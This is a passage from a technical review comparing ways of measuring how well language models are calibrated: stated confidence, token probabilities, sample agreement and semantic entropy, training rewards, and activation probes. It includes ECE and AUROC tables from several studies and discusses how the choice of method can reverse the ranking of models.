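| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 / 0.075 | 0.216 / 0.265 / 0.151 | 0.432 / 0.440 / 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

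One stated guess had a lower ECE than sample agreement in 12 of the 15 cases, and four stated guesses did in 14. One stated guess also kept its advantage on SciQ after a one-parameter recalibration, with a lower ECE than sample agreement for all five models.

Changing the elicitation method also reverses a ranking in the table. On SciQ, Llama 2 had the highest ECE of the five models when confidence was measured by sample agreement, and the lowest when the model gave one guess and stated its confidence. Its first place means little, because GPT-4 and Claude 2 were within 0.008 of it. The reversal between Llama 2 and Claude 1 is harder to attribute to noise, because Claude 1's ECE was 0.050 lower than Llama 2's under sample agreement and 0.069 higher under stated confidence. Accuracy may also have differed between the methods, since the sampled score is for the most common of ten answers and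 the stated score is for the answer in a single reply.

Changing only the form of the request can also reverse which of two models looks better calibrated. On SciQ, when the models gave four guesses, Claude 2 had a lower ECE than Llama 2 (0.048 versus 0.105). On the verbal scale with survey numbers, Llama 2 had the lower ECE (0.071 versus 0.238). Llama 2's advantage on the verbal scale didn't extend to TriviaQA, where its ECE of 0.179 was the worst of the five models.

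The next year, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) reported a contrary result in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*. They compared stated confidence with actual token probabilities on Natural Questions, a set of Google search queries. For stated confidence, they asked four models to answer each question and then write "certain" or "uncertain". For token confidence, they labelled an answer "certain" if the average log probability of its tokens was above a threshold, and "uncertain" otherwise. They chose the threshold that worked best on a fifth of the questions. They then scored each method by how often its label matched the outcome, counting "certain" as a match for a right answer and "uncertain" as a match for a wrong one.

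| Model | Accuracy | Match, stated | Match, token | Match if always "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.296 | 0.451 | 0.725 | 0.704 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.299 | 0.626 | 0.719 | 0.702 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 0.402 | 0.518 | 0.655 | 0.598 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.423 | 0.525 | 0.674 | 0.577 |

Token confidence did better than stated confidence for all four models. The last column, which follows from the accuracies, shows how well giving every answer the same label would have done. Llama 2 and Mistral were wrong about 70% of the time, so labelling every answer "uncertain" would have matched the outcome almost as often as their token scores did. The fitted threshold came close to doing that, labelling 88% and 90% of their answers "uncertain". Most of the advantage for these two models therefore came from the labelled examples, which were used to set the threshold and reflected how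 often the models were wrong. Stated confidence used no labelled examples. It still did worse than a constant label for every model, and for the two GPT models the token scores clearly carried information.

Llama 2 and Mistral are useful to compare because they were almost equally accurate. Mistral looked much better calibrated when measured by stated confidence. Llama 2 led by only 0.007 when measured by token confidence, which is best treated as a tie.

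A binary label is a crude form of stated confidence, but newer work using numbers found a similar result. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested 11 models on four sets of factual questions, asking for a numerical confidence after each answer. Averaged over models, stated confidence had a higher ECE and a lower AUROC than length-normalized likelihood on every set. The ECEs ranged from 0.15 against 0.08 on SciQ to 0.61 against 0.39 on PopQA.

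GPT-4o was an exception. Across all four datasets, its ECE was 0.258 by stated confidence and 0.264 by token confidence, while the averages for all the models work out to about 0.42 and 0.29. So GPT-4o looked much better than average by stated confidence but only slightly better by token confidence. These figures don't control for accuracy, but they suggest that the effect of the method depends on the model, which can reverse a ranking.

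### Whether the number is about the claim

If a model's stated confidence reflects the claim and not its wording, it should stay the same when the model rephrases an answer and change when the model gives a different answer. Xia and colleagues tested both predictions by sampling ten answers per question, grouping them by meaning, and comparing confidence scores within and between groups.

The first half of the prediction held. Stated confidence changed little between differently worded answers with the same meaning, and was steadier than length-normalized likelihood on all four datasets. But it also changed little between answers with different meanings. The paper measures sensitivity as the average difference in score between two groups of answers with different meanings, minus the average difference within one group. Sensitivity was 0.03 to 0.08 for stated confidence, 0.16 to 0.20 for length-normalized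 likelihood, and 0.18 to 0.28 for P(True).

The sensitivity of stated confidence was almost the same when one of the two answers was right and the other wrong (0.089) as when both were right or both wrong (0.084). For P(True), it was 0.347 in the first case and 0.231 in the second. This fits Kim and Kang's finding that right answers and plausible wrong ones often received the same number. The stated number often seems to reflect the question, or the model's usual level of confidence, more than the particular answer. That can still give a low ECE, but it weakens the argument that stated confidence is about the truth of the claim.

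### Favourite numbers, scales and wording

Models also state very few different numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for an integer from 0 to 100 on questions from MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2's most common value was 95, which it gave for 42% of its answers, and 85% of those were right. Meta's two Llama 4 models most often gave 90.

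All six models bunch their scores, but at different numbers, which can affect a ranking. GPT-5.2 and Gemini had similar accuracy (81% and 78%) but ECEs of 0.08 and 0.15. If Gemini had written 95 wherever it wrote 100, its mean confidence would have dropped by about 0.034, and its ECE by about the same amount if it remained overconfident. So a preference for one round number over another could account for about half of the difference in ECE.

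Dai and Wang then changed the scale and converted every reply to a number from 0 to 1. The ends of the scale always meant "no confidence" and "absolute certainty", even when it started at 60.

| Model | ECE on 0–100 | ECE on 0–20 | ECE on 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
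| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The 0–20 scale was better for every model. Dai and Wang attribute this to its having fewer round numbers. In the two open models they examined, multiples of five received more than 92% of the probability when the model wrote its confidence on the 0–100 scale, and less than 70% on the 0–20 scale.

The choice of scale mostly doesn't affect rankings. Moving from 0–100 to 0–20 improved all six models by similar amounts, and no pair strictly changed places. Gemini did overtake Qwen3-235B on the 60–100 scale, but the gap was only 0.02 before and after, and few evaluators would choose that scale. Comparing models across different scales is more likely to mislead. Maverick beats Scout on every scale in the table, yet Scout looks better if it is measured on 0–20 and Maverick on 0–100. Odd scales also exclude more answers from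 some models than from others. When the range was 3 to 38, GPT-5.2 gave a clearly out-of-range number 8.6% of the time and Qwen3-30B 21.2%.

The wording of the request for confidence has a similar effect. Xia and colleagues tested seven versions. Three asked for a probability on different numerical ranges, two replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", and two offered verbal scales, one of them as a multiple-choice list. For the same question, the standard deviation of the score across the seven versions averaged 0.087. It was only 0.014 when they reworded the request for the answer and kept the request for confidence the same. Part of the larger figure comes from converting words to numbers, since "Almost certain" counts as 0.95 and a model that would have written 100% can't reach 1.

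Scores from different versions agreed less well in models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, especially when the multiple-choice list was one of the versions. The evaluator's choice of words can therefore affect a comparison between a small model and a large one more than a comparison between two large ones. Xia and colleagues do not report ECE for each version, so their results don't show whether changing the version would reverse the ranking of any two models.

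### Correcting the number with rival answers

One remedy is to ask about the alternatives as well. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, start from the observation that a model may accept a claim simply because the prompt contains it. In their example, a model that has no idea who Kang Ji-hwan is gives 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Both can't be right. Their method, DINCo, has the model generate rival answers, or distractors, asks about each one separately, and divides by the total:

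$$c' = \frac{c_0}{\max\left(1,\; c_0 + \sum_i w_i c_i\right)}$$

Here $c_0$ is the confidence in the original answer and $c_i$ is the confidence in distractor $i$. The weight $w_i$ comes from a second, smaller model, and is low if the distractor duplicates another or does not contradict the original answer. With the two birth years and weights of 1, the corrected score is 0.6/1.2, or 0.5. The full method then averages this score with sample agreement, so it is a hybrid.

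Most of the experiments correct P(True), but a version for closed models corrects stated numbers. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tried it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions written to be hard for leading models:

| Score | GPT-4.1: ECE | GPT-4.1: AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash: ECE | Gemini 2.5 Flash: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.547 | 0.644 | 0.409 | 0.617 |
| Several guesses with stated probabilities | 0.338 | 0.632 | 0.535 | 0.566 |
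| Stated confidence, corrected | 0.213 | 0.607 | 0.208 | 0.595 |
| Sample agreement | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |
| Average of corrected score and agreement | 0.161 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.697 |

The correction lowered the scores to a more reasonable level but did little to improve how they ranked the answers. Averaging the corrected scores with sample agreement gave the lowest ECE in the table, but a worse AUROC than sample agreement alone, by a wide margin for GPT-4.1. Sample agreement alone is therefore the better way here to find the answers most likely to be wrong.

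The ranking of the two models also depends on the method. Gemini has the lower ECE when confidence is measured by P(True), GPT-4.1 has the lower ECE when the models state several guesses, and the two are level after the correction. Part of the reversal may come from differences in the answers being scored, because the prompt for several guesses can produce a different answer from the one that P(True) scores. Still, the leads are large, at 0.138 and 0.197 in opposite directions.

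### Training models to state better numbers

Developers can also train the number directly. Ordinary training gives them little reason to expect a good one, since a reward for correct answers ignores whatever confidence the model writes beside them. Damani and colleagues (2026) add a term for confidence in a method called RLCR. With $z$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ the stated confidence, the reward is

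$$R = z - (c - z)^2.$$

The second term is the Brier penalty. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward simplifies to $p^2 - (c-p)^2$. The model gains by being right more often and by stating $p$ accurately, and it can't gain by giving worse answers that are easier to be sure about.

A practical obstacle is that in reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the responses it produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. They also prove that the effect of training on any particular number is at most proportional to how often the model writes it, so a model that almost never writes "30%" will be slow to learn when 30% is the right number to write.

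Wang and colleagues' solution, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times. The target confidence for an answer is halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and that answer's own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 30 were right, a right answer gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. Wang and colleagues balance the examples so that every target value appears equally often, and they train the model to imitate the reasoning only when the answer is right. The results below are for Qwen3-8B, trained on mathematics and tested on eight mathematical and eight general benchmarks.

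| Training | Maths: accuracy | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC | General: accuracy | General: ECE | General: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

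Training is a strong answer to the complaint that stated numbers are bad, because it improves AUROC as well as ECE. It also changes which scale is best. Dai and Wang's untrained models did better with 21 values (steps of 0.05) than with 101, but after CalibSFT and RLCR the 101-value scale did better, with an ECE on mathematics of 0.086 against 0.121.

Such training complicates comparisons between models, though. It lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE on mathematics by 0.26, nearly three times the gap between the best and worst of Dai and Wang's six models on the 0–100 scale. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ, but it suggests that whether a developer trains a model's stated confidence could matter more than most other differences between models.

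A developer could change a model's stated confidence without changing any other signal. Lin and colleagues kept GPT-3's original answers fixed and trained the model only to state its confidence in them. A company could build a product the same way, with one copy of a model answering and a trained copy stating the confidence. The token probabilities of the answers and the agreement among repeated answers would stay the same, but the ranking of models by stated confidence might change completely.

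When the same model answers and states its confidence, the effects are harder to separate. Wang and colleagues report that CalibSFT also improved calibration measured by token probabilities and by agreement, so training on the stated number can improve the other scores too. The reward doesn't guarantee this, because it depends only on the answer and the stated number. If one model overtakes another on stated confidence, an evaluator therefore needs to measure a second signal to tell whether the model has changed more broadly or has only learned to state better numbers.

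The choice of test questions also matters more for trained models. RLCR cut the ECE of Qwen3-8B by 58% on mathematics, the subject it was trained on, but by only 34% on the general benchmarks. Adding CalibSFT increased the reductions to 75% and 61%, which narrowed the gap. A model trained this way could lead other models in calibration on mathematics problems and lose much of that lead on trivia, even with the same prompt and confidence scale.

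## The case for measuring agreement among repeated answers

Sample agreement, like stated confidence, needs only a model's output text. It measures how often the model gives the same answer when the evaluator repeats the question, so a habit of writing "95%" does not affect it.

Measuring agreement also avoids two problems with token probabilities. First, an evaluator can count "Ulan Bator" and "Ulaanbaatar" as one answer and add their shares together. Second, repeating the whole process, including the reasoning, estimates how often the model reaches an answer by any chain of reasoning, so the answer 42 in the earlier example would score about 0.6 instead of nearly 1.

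An answer the model gives 60% of the time does not necessarily have a 60% chance of being right. The method works only to the extent that right answers tend to recur and wrong ones tend to vary.

### From ten answers to a score

The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample $k$ answers to the question, with the same prompt and a fixed temperature above zero.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
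3. Divide the number of answers that match the scored answer by $k$.

Suppose $k$ is 10 and the question is again the capital of Mongolia. The model writes "Ulan Bator" four times, "Ulaanbaatar" three times, "Astana" twice and "Bishkek" once. The first two are spellings of the same name, so "Ulan Bator" scores 0.7 and "Astana" scores 0.2. An evaluator who matched exact strings would give "Ulan Bator" only 0.4.

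The evaluator also has to choose which answer to score. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) scores the most common answer among the samples. Another option is to generate a separate answer at a low temperature and compare the samples with it. That answer might match none of the ten samples and score 0, but on a four-option question the most common of ten answers can't score below 0.3.

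Ten samples allow only eleven possible scores, and each score is noisy. If the model gives an answer 70% of the time, about 30% of ten-sample sets will give that answer a score of 0.5 or lower, or 0.9 or higher. When the scored answer is generated separately, this noise adds $q(1-q)/k$ to the expected Brier score, where $q$ is the true rate at which the model gives the answer and $k$ is the number of samples. For $q = 0.7$, that is 0.021 with ten samples and 0.042 with five. The noise adds nothing for a model that always repeats itself, so a small $k$ favours models whose answers vary little, whether or not they are right.

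### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, turned the groups into a measure of uncertainty called semantic entropy. They put two answers in the same group if each one implies the other in the context of the question, and a small language model trained to recognize implication makes that judgement. It was right about 92.7% of the TriviaQA answers that they checked by hand. With $p_g$ for the total probability of the answers in group $g$,

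$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_g p_g \ln p_g.$$

The original version computes $p_g$ from token probabilities. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) added a version that uses the share of samples in each group instead, so it needs only the answers' text. In the Mongolian example, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.80. Counting the two spellings as different answers would raise it to 1.28. The entropy is 0 when all ten answers agree and 2.30 when all ten differ.

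Semantic entropy describes the question as a whole and is not a probability, so an evaluator has to map it onto the range from 0 to 1 before computing ECE.

Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of task and model, with ten samples per question. P(True) averaged 0.698, and an entropy computed without grouping the answers by meaning averaged 0.691. Grouping therefore seems to matter a great deal, but the grouping rule can separate answers that agree. When Llama 2 answered a question about the launch of a television service, some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The rule put these in different groups, so the model appeared uncertain about a date it had given consistently.

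Researchers are still revising the rule for grouping answers. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups them by the distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Wang and Zhang found that methods based on implication generally separated right answers from wrong ones better than those based on embeddings. They suggest this is because two answers with different dates or names can have very similar embeddings.

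### Agreement against stated confidence

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) provided much of the early evidence for measuring agreement in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*. They tested GPT-3.5 on five datasets covering arithmetic, dates, law, business ethics and common sense. To get the agreement scores, they had the model reason step by step and answer each question five times.

| Method | Replies | Mean ECE | Mean AUROC |
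|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after reasoning | 1 | 0.250 | 0.564 |
| Several guesses with stated probabilities | 1 | 0.178 | 0.652 |
| Agreement, same prompt each time | 5 | 0.187 | 0.730 |
| Agreement, question reworded each time | 5 | 0.243 | 0.692 |
| Agreement, with misleading hints | 5 | 0.173 | 0.696 |

Most of the gain in AUROC came from a few datasets. Repeating the prompt raised AUROC from 0.548 to 0.927 on GSM8K, but only from 0.598 to 0.608 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. Asking for several guesses gave a slightly lower ECE than measuring agreement did, but the answers were much worse, since GPT-3.5 solved 22.8% of the GSM8K problems without step-by-step reasoning, compared with 80.3% with it.

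The advantage is clearer in AUROC than in ECE, where Tian and colleagues' results favoured stated confidence.

Wang and Zhang ran a broader comparison in 2026, with 24 methods, four models and 500 questions from each of four datasets. They drew five samples per question at a temperature of 1. On the three datasets with open questions, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.761, compared with 0.722 for a single confidence stated after reasoning. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, semantic entropy scored lower, at 0.692 compared with 0.758, possibly because the models repeated the same misconception in every sample.

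The method also changed the order of the models. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA, with the accuracy of the answers that came with the stated numbers:

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.8% | 0.787 | 0.708 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.5% | 0.737 | 0.810 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.0% | 0.735 | 0.728 |
| Qwen3-30B | 72.0% | 0.692 | 0.824 |

GPT-5-mini went from first to last, and Qwen3-30B went from last to first. GPT-5-mini also fell from first to last on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. Recalibrating the confidence scores with a strictly increasing function could not undo these reversals. However, the models differ in accuracy, and GPT-5-mini got fewer than 60 of the 500 TriviaQA questions wrong, so its AUROC is estimated from few errors.

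Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini may vary its wording more than the other models do. If so, part of the reversal comes from a grouping rule that counts reworded answers as different answers, and a better rule would move GPT-5-mini up without any change in the model.

### Repeated errors

A model can give the same wrong answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy detects only errors that vary from sample to sample, not those a model has learned from bad data.

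Ding measured how common repeated errors are on hard questions. In a graduate course, 53 participants each drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, for 265,000 answers in all. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. Agreement and correctness were positively related in every condition, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

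Agreement was least informative for the largest model, GPT-4.1. On GPQA, its most common answer made up 89% of its repeated answers on average but was right only 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini averaged 82% agreement and was right 52% of the time. GPT-4.1 therefore had the higher ECE, at 0.41 against 0.30. Even when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, 48% of the answers it settled on were wrong. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, but in a controlled rerun on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 again showed more agreement at equal accuracy.

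Asking a second model does not reliably expose these errors. On 15 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times, about twice as often as expected by chance. Some of these shared answers may have been marked wrong because of mistakes in the answer key.

Repeating an identical prompt also hides how much the model's answers depend on the prompt. When Ding reordered the options on 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content as before for only 35% of them. Some of the agreement among its repeated answers was therefore on an option's position rather than its content. Shuffling the options between samples would reveal this.

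A smaller part of the audit compared agreement with other scores for GPT-4.1 mini, using 50 questions from each benchmark. On GPQA, the correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence averaged over ten replies, and 0.19 for P(True). The 95% interval for agreement was 0.05 to 0.57, so the comparison does not establish which score is best. Stated confidence was readable for only 39 of the 50 GPQA questions and 3 of the 50 AIME questions.

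Post-training could produce this kind of overconfidence. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 60% of some group of questions, and the model gives that answer in 60% of samples. If further training makes it give the same answer in 95% of samples, agreement rises but accuracy stays at 60%. Ding considers this a possible explanation for GPT-4.1's results but did not test it. Recalibration could lower the scores, but it could not give different scores to answers that all had a score of 1.

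### Temperature and fixed settings

Changing the sampling temperature changes how often the same model's answers agree. At temperature zero, apart from small technical variations, every sample is the same, so every answer scores 1. Kuhn and colleagues report that temperature and sampling method can both significantly affect how well semantic entropy works.

Agreement depends on sampling temperature, which becomes a problem for comparisons when providers control the settings. Suppose two identical models answer two-option questions, always giving one letter a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3, and the more likely letter is right 70% of the time. An evaluator requests a temperature of 0.5 from both, but one provider always samples at 1. That model's agreement is about 0.70. For the other model, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them, which raises agreement to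 0.49/0.58, or about 0.84. With many samples, the model sampled at 1 has an ECE near 0, and the model sampled at 0.5 has an ECE of about 0.14.

Ding ran into this difficulty when he extended the audit to three Claude models. He could not control the temperature and drew only 10 samples per question, so he does not compare their scores directly with GPT-4.1's. Among the Claude models, he found a similar pattern. Opus 4.7 gave the most consistent answers but had lower accuracy and a higher ECE (0.35 against 0.24) than Sonnet 4.6.

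### The cost of ten answers

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, so comparing their level of agreement against a single stated confidence also means comparing methods that use unequal amounts of computation. An evaluator can save some of that computation by stopping early when the answers agree. In Ding's simulations, this cut the average number of samples from 50 to 19.8 without making the majority answer less accurate.

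Stated confidence also improves with more samples. When Wang and Zhang pooled the stated confidence from five replies, AUROC on open questions rose from 0.722 to 0.808, compared with 0.761 for semantic entropy with the same number of samples. The pooled number falls when the replies disagree, so it reflects agreement as well as stated confidence. Still, the result suggests that an evaluator who collects five replies should record the confidence stated in each as well as count the answers.

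Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested whether stated confidence would match semantic entropy if the model spent the extra computation on reasoning. They gave 270 questions to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. To measure semantic entropy, they had the model write ten short answers to each question without reasoning. To get its stated confidence, they had it reason up to a fixed number of tokens, and the software added "Wait," whenever it tried to stop early.

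| Questions | Stated, no reasoning: AUROC | Stated, about 220 tokens: accuracy | Stated, about 220 tokens: AUROC | Semantic entropy: accuracy | Semantic entropy: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.66 | 53% | 0.84 | 47% | 0.89 |
| Mathematical | 0.59 | 56% | 0.73 | 25% | 0.86 |
| All | 0.56 | 55% | 0.72 | 37% | 0.88 |

Semantic entropy used about 220 tokens per question, so the last four columns compare methods at roughly equal token use. Stated confidence nearly matched semantic entropy on factual questions, but on mathematics it needed about 3,500 tokens to do so, some fifteen times as many. Reasoning also more than doubled accuracy on mathematics, which many users would value more than better detection of errors in less accurate answers. Because accuracy differed, the two AUROCs describe different sets of errors. Sampling ten reasoned answers would remove that difference but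 use ten times as many tokens as sampling one.

Podolak and Verma then had a second model, GPT-4o mini, read the reasoning and estimate how uncertain the final answer was. With the longest reasoning, its estimates had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for the first model's own stated confidence. The stated number may be mostly a summary of the alternatives the first model had already written down, which would make long reasoning a form of repeated sampling within one reply. Podolak and Verma go further and conclude that the model has no confidence signal it can report directly. But their experiments examined only text, so they can't rule out a signal in the activations that the model doesn't put into words.

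## The case for training a probe on the model's activations

A probe is trained to detect that signal directly in the model's activations. Each layer of a language model computes several thousand activations for every token. The token probabilities come from the last layer, so activations elsewhere can hold information that never reaches the output.

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives a reason to expect a model's activations to contain some information about correctness. A model cannot take back a token it has written. After "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings remain, and GPT-4 went on to say, falsely, that Pluto is the smallest dwarf planet. Whether a statement is true also affects what text is likely to follow it, so information about its truth can help a model predict that text, even when the information comes too late to prevent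 the mistake.

A trained probe also takes little compute, because it adds only one weighted sum to what the model already computes. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes less compute than generating a single token, while stated confidence often takes hundreds of tokens and sample agreement takes several full answers.

### Training and testing a probe

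The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Put a large set of questions to the model and label each answer right ($z = 1$) or wrong ($z = 0$).
2. Record the activations $h$ at one layer and one token. The last token of the question gives a score before the model answers, and the last token of the answer gives a score for that answer.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts $z$ from $h$.
4. Repeat this for other layers, keep the layer that does best on a validation set, and measure calibration on questions that played no part in the fitting or the choice.

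With one weight in $w$ for each activation and a constant $b$, the confidence score is

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Training picks the $w$ and $b$ that minimize

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl[z_i \ln c_i + (1-z_i)\ln(1-c_i)\bigr] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The last term keeps the weights small. Without it, a probe with 4,096 weights and a few hundred labels could fit its training answers perfectly and still fail on new ones.

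Researchers also vary what the probe is trained to predict. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) fits probes either to right-or-wrong labels or to the share of 50 sampled answers that were right. The share suits a confidence score for the question as a whole. Yang and colleagues used 100 answers per question and found that training on ten worked almost as well.

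### From P(IK) to semantic entropy probes

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues trained a predictor called P(IK), for the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained an extra output of the model to predict how many would be right. They also retrained the rest of the model, which a probe in the strict sense leaves unchanged. On new trivia questions, the larger predictors were very well calibrated. The score also responded to information in the prompt. On a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, adding an article about Idaho's to the prompt raised the score from 18% to 78%.

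The predictor trained on trivia was often poorly calibrated on other tasks. On arithmetic, it ranked the questions well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated, and its Brier score was 0.194. Adding arithmetic and two other tasks to the training data cut the Brier score to 0.042. On LAMBADA, which asks for the missing last word of a passage, the trivia-trained predictor ranked the questions poorly and gave almost all of them low scores, with an AUROC of 0.606 and a Brier score of 0.431.

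Azaria and Mitchell left the model unchanged and trained a small neural network on its activations. They used statements on six topics, about half of them true, and always tested the network on a topic left out of its training. For one model, OPT-6.7b, the network's accuracy averaged 71% using the 20th of 32 layers and 64% using the last. Showing the model a few labelled examples and asking it to judge each statement gave about 54%. These results suggest that the activations carry information that the model's own answers don't express well. They measure only classification accuracy, so they don't show whether the network's probabilities are calibrated.

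Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, replaced the correctness labels with semantic entropy. They sampled ten answers to each question, computed their semantic entropy, and trained a logistic regression on the model's activations to predict whether it was high or low. Training requires no answer key, and the trained probe needs only one answer, or none if it reads the activations at the last token of the question. On familiar tasks, it detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness. On new tasks, its AUROC was 2 to 10 percentage points higher than theirs on average, depending on the model, but still below that of semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

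Kossen and colleagues suggest that a correctness probe may learn cues peculiar to its training set, such as which subjects the model is bad at. Their own semantic entropy probe could also use shortcuts. It did suspiciously well on a set of biomedical questions even from early layers, probably because many were yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for varied answers. Like semantic entropy itself, such a probe can't be expected to catch errors the model repeats every time, and an evaluator has to map its output to the probability that an answer is right.

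### Probes for judges and probes before the answer

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, applied probes to models that judge which of two responses is better. They trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token, using the Brier score as the loss, and tested it on held-out comparisons and on two unfamiliar sets, JudgeBench and the easier RewardBench. These are the ECEs for Llama 70B:

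| Test set | Stated confidence | Agreement, ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 0.131 | 0.208 | 0.025 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.243 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.052 | 0.067 |

The pattern held across six of the other standard judges, with the probe beating stated confidence every time on JudgeBench and losing every time on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the probe's cautious scores are too low when the judge is nearly always right, while a judge that always sounds confident looks well calibrated on easy questions.

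Two details limit what we can conclude from the result about hidden information. Radharapu and colleagues had each judge write about its uncertainty before giving a verdict, so the probe could draw on what the judge had already stated. On JudgeBench, the Llama 70B probe had an AUROC of only 0.58, so its low ECE came mostly from having an average confidence close to the judge's accuracy.

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, read the activations before the model had written anything. For each of six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, they subtracted the average activations on TriviaQA questions the model got wrong from the average on those it got right, then scored new questions by how far their activations lay in that direction. This probe had a higher AUROC than stated confidence in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. It worked reasonably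 well with 160 training questions, and as well with 2,560 as with the full 48,540.

For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC was 0.826 on trivia and 0.880 on questions about which country a city is in, but 0.499 on GSM8K's word problems, which is no better than chance. No method predicted success on GSM8K well for any of the models. The scores are distances, not probabilities, so the study shows that activations help rank questions by how likely the model is to answer correctly, but it does not measure calibration.

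### The model or the question

A probe might only recognize hard questions, in which case its score would reflect the questions more than the model. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues checked this by training a second classifier on embeddings of the question's text instead of the model's activations. On trivia, this classifier predicted success better than the probe for five of the six models. On the other factual datasets and simple arithmetic, the probe was better in nearly every case. That advantage, unlike a high AUROC on familiar questions, is good evidence that the activations contain information about the model beyond what the question's text reveals.

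Kadavath and colleagues had tried a more direct test with two models of the same design but different training data. On trivia questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On questions that only B answered correctly, A's average was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. Each predictor reflected its own model's knowledge to some degree, but a difference of about six percentage points is small when one model was right and the other wrong.

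Two later papers cast more doubt on probes for truth. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) concludes that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. If so, a memorized falsehood could look much like a fact in the model's activations.

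### How much of the calibration comes from training

For anyone ranking models, the more serious problem is that logistic regression builds part of the calibration in. At the minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to $b$ is zero, which gives

$$\sum_i c_i = \sum_i z_i.$$

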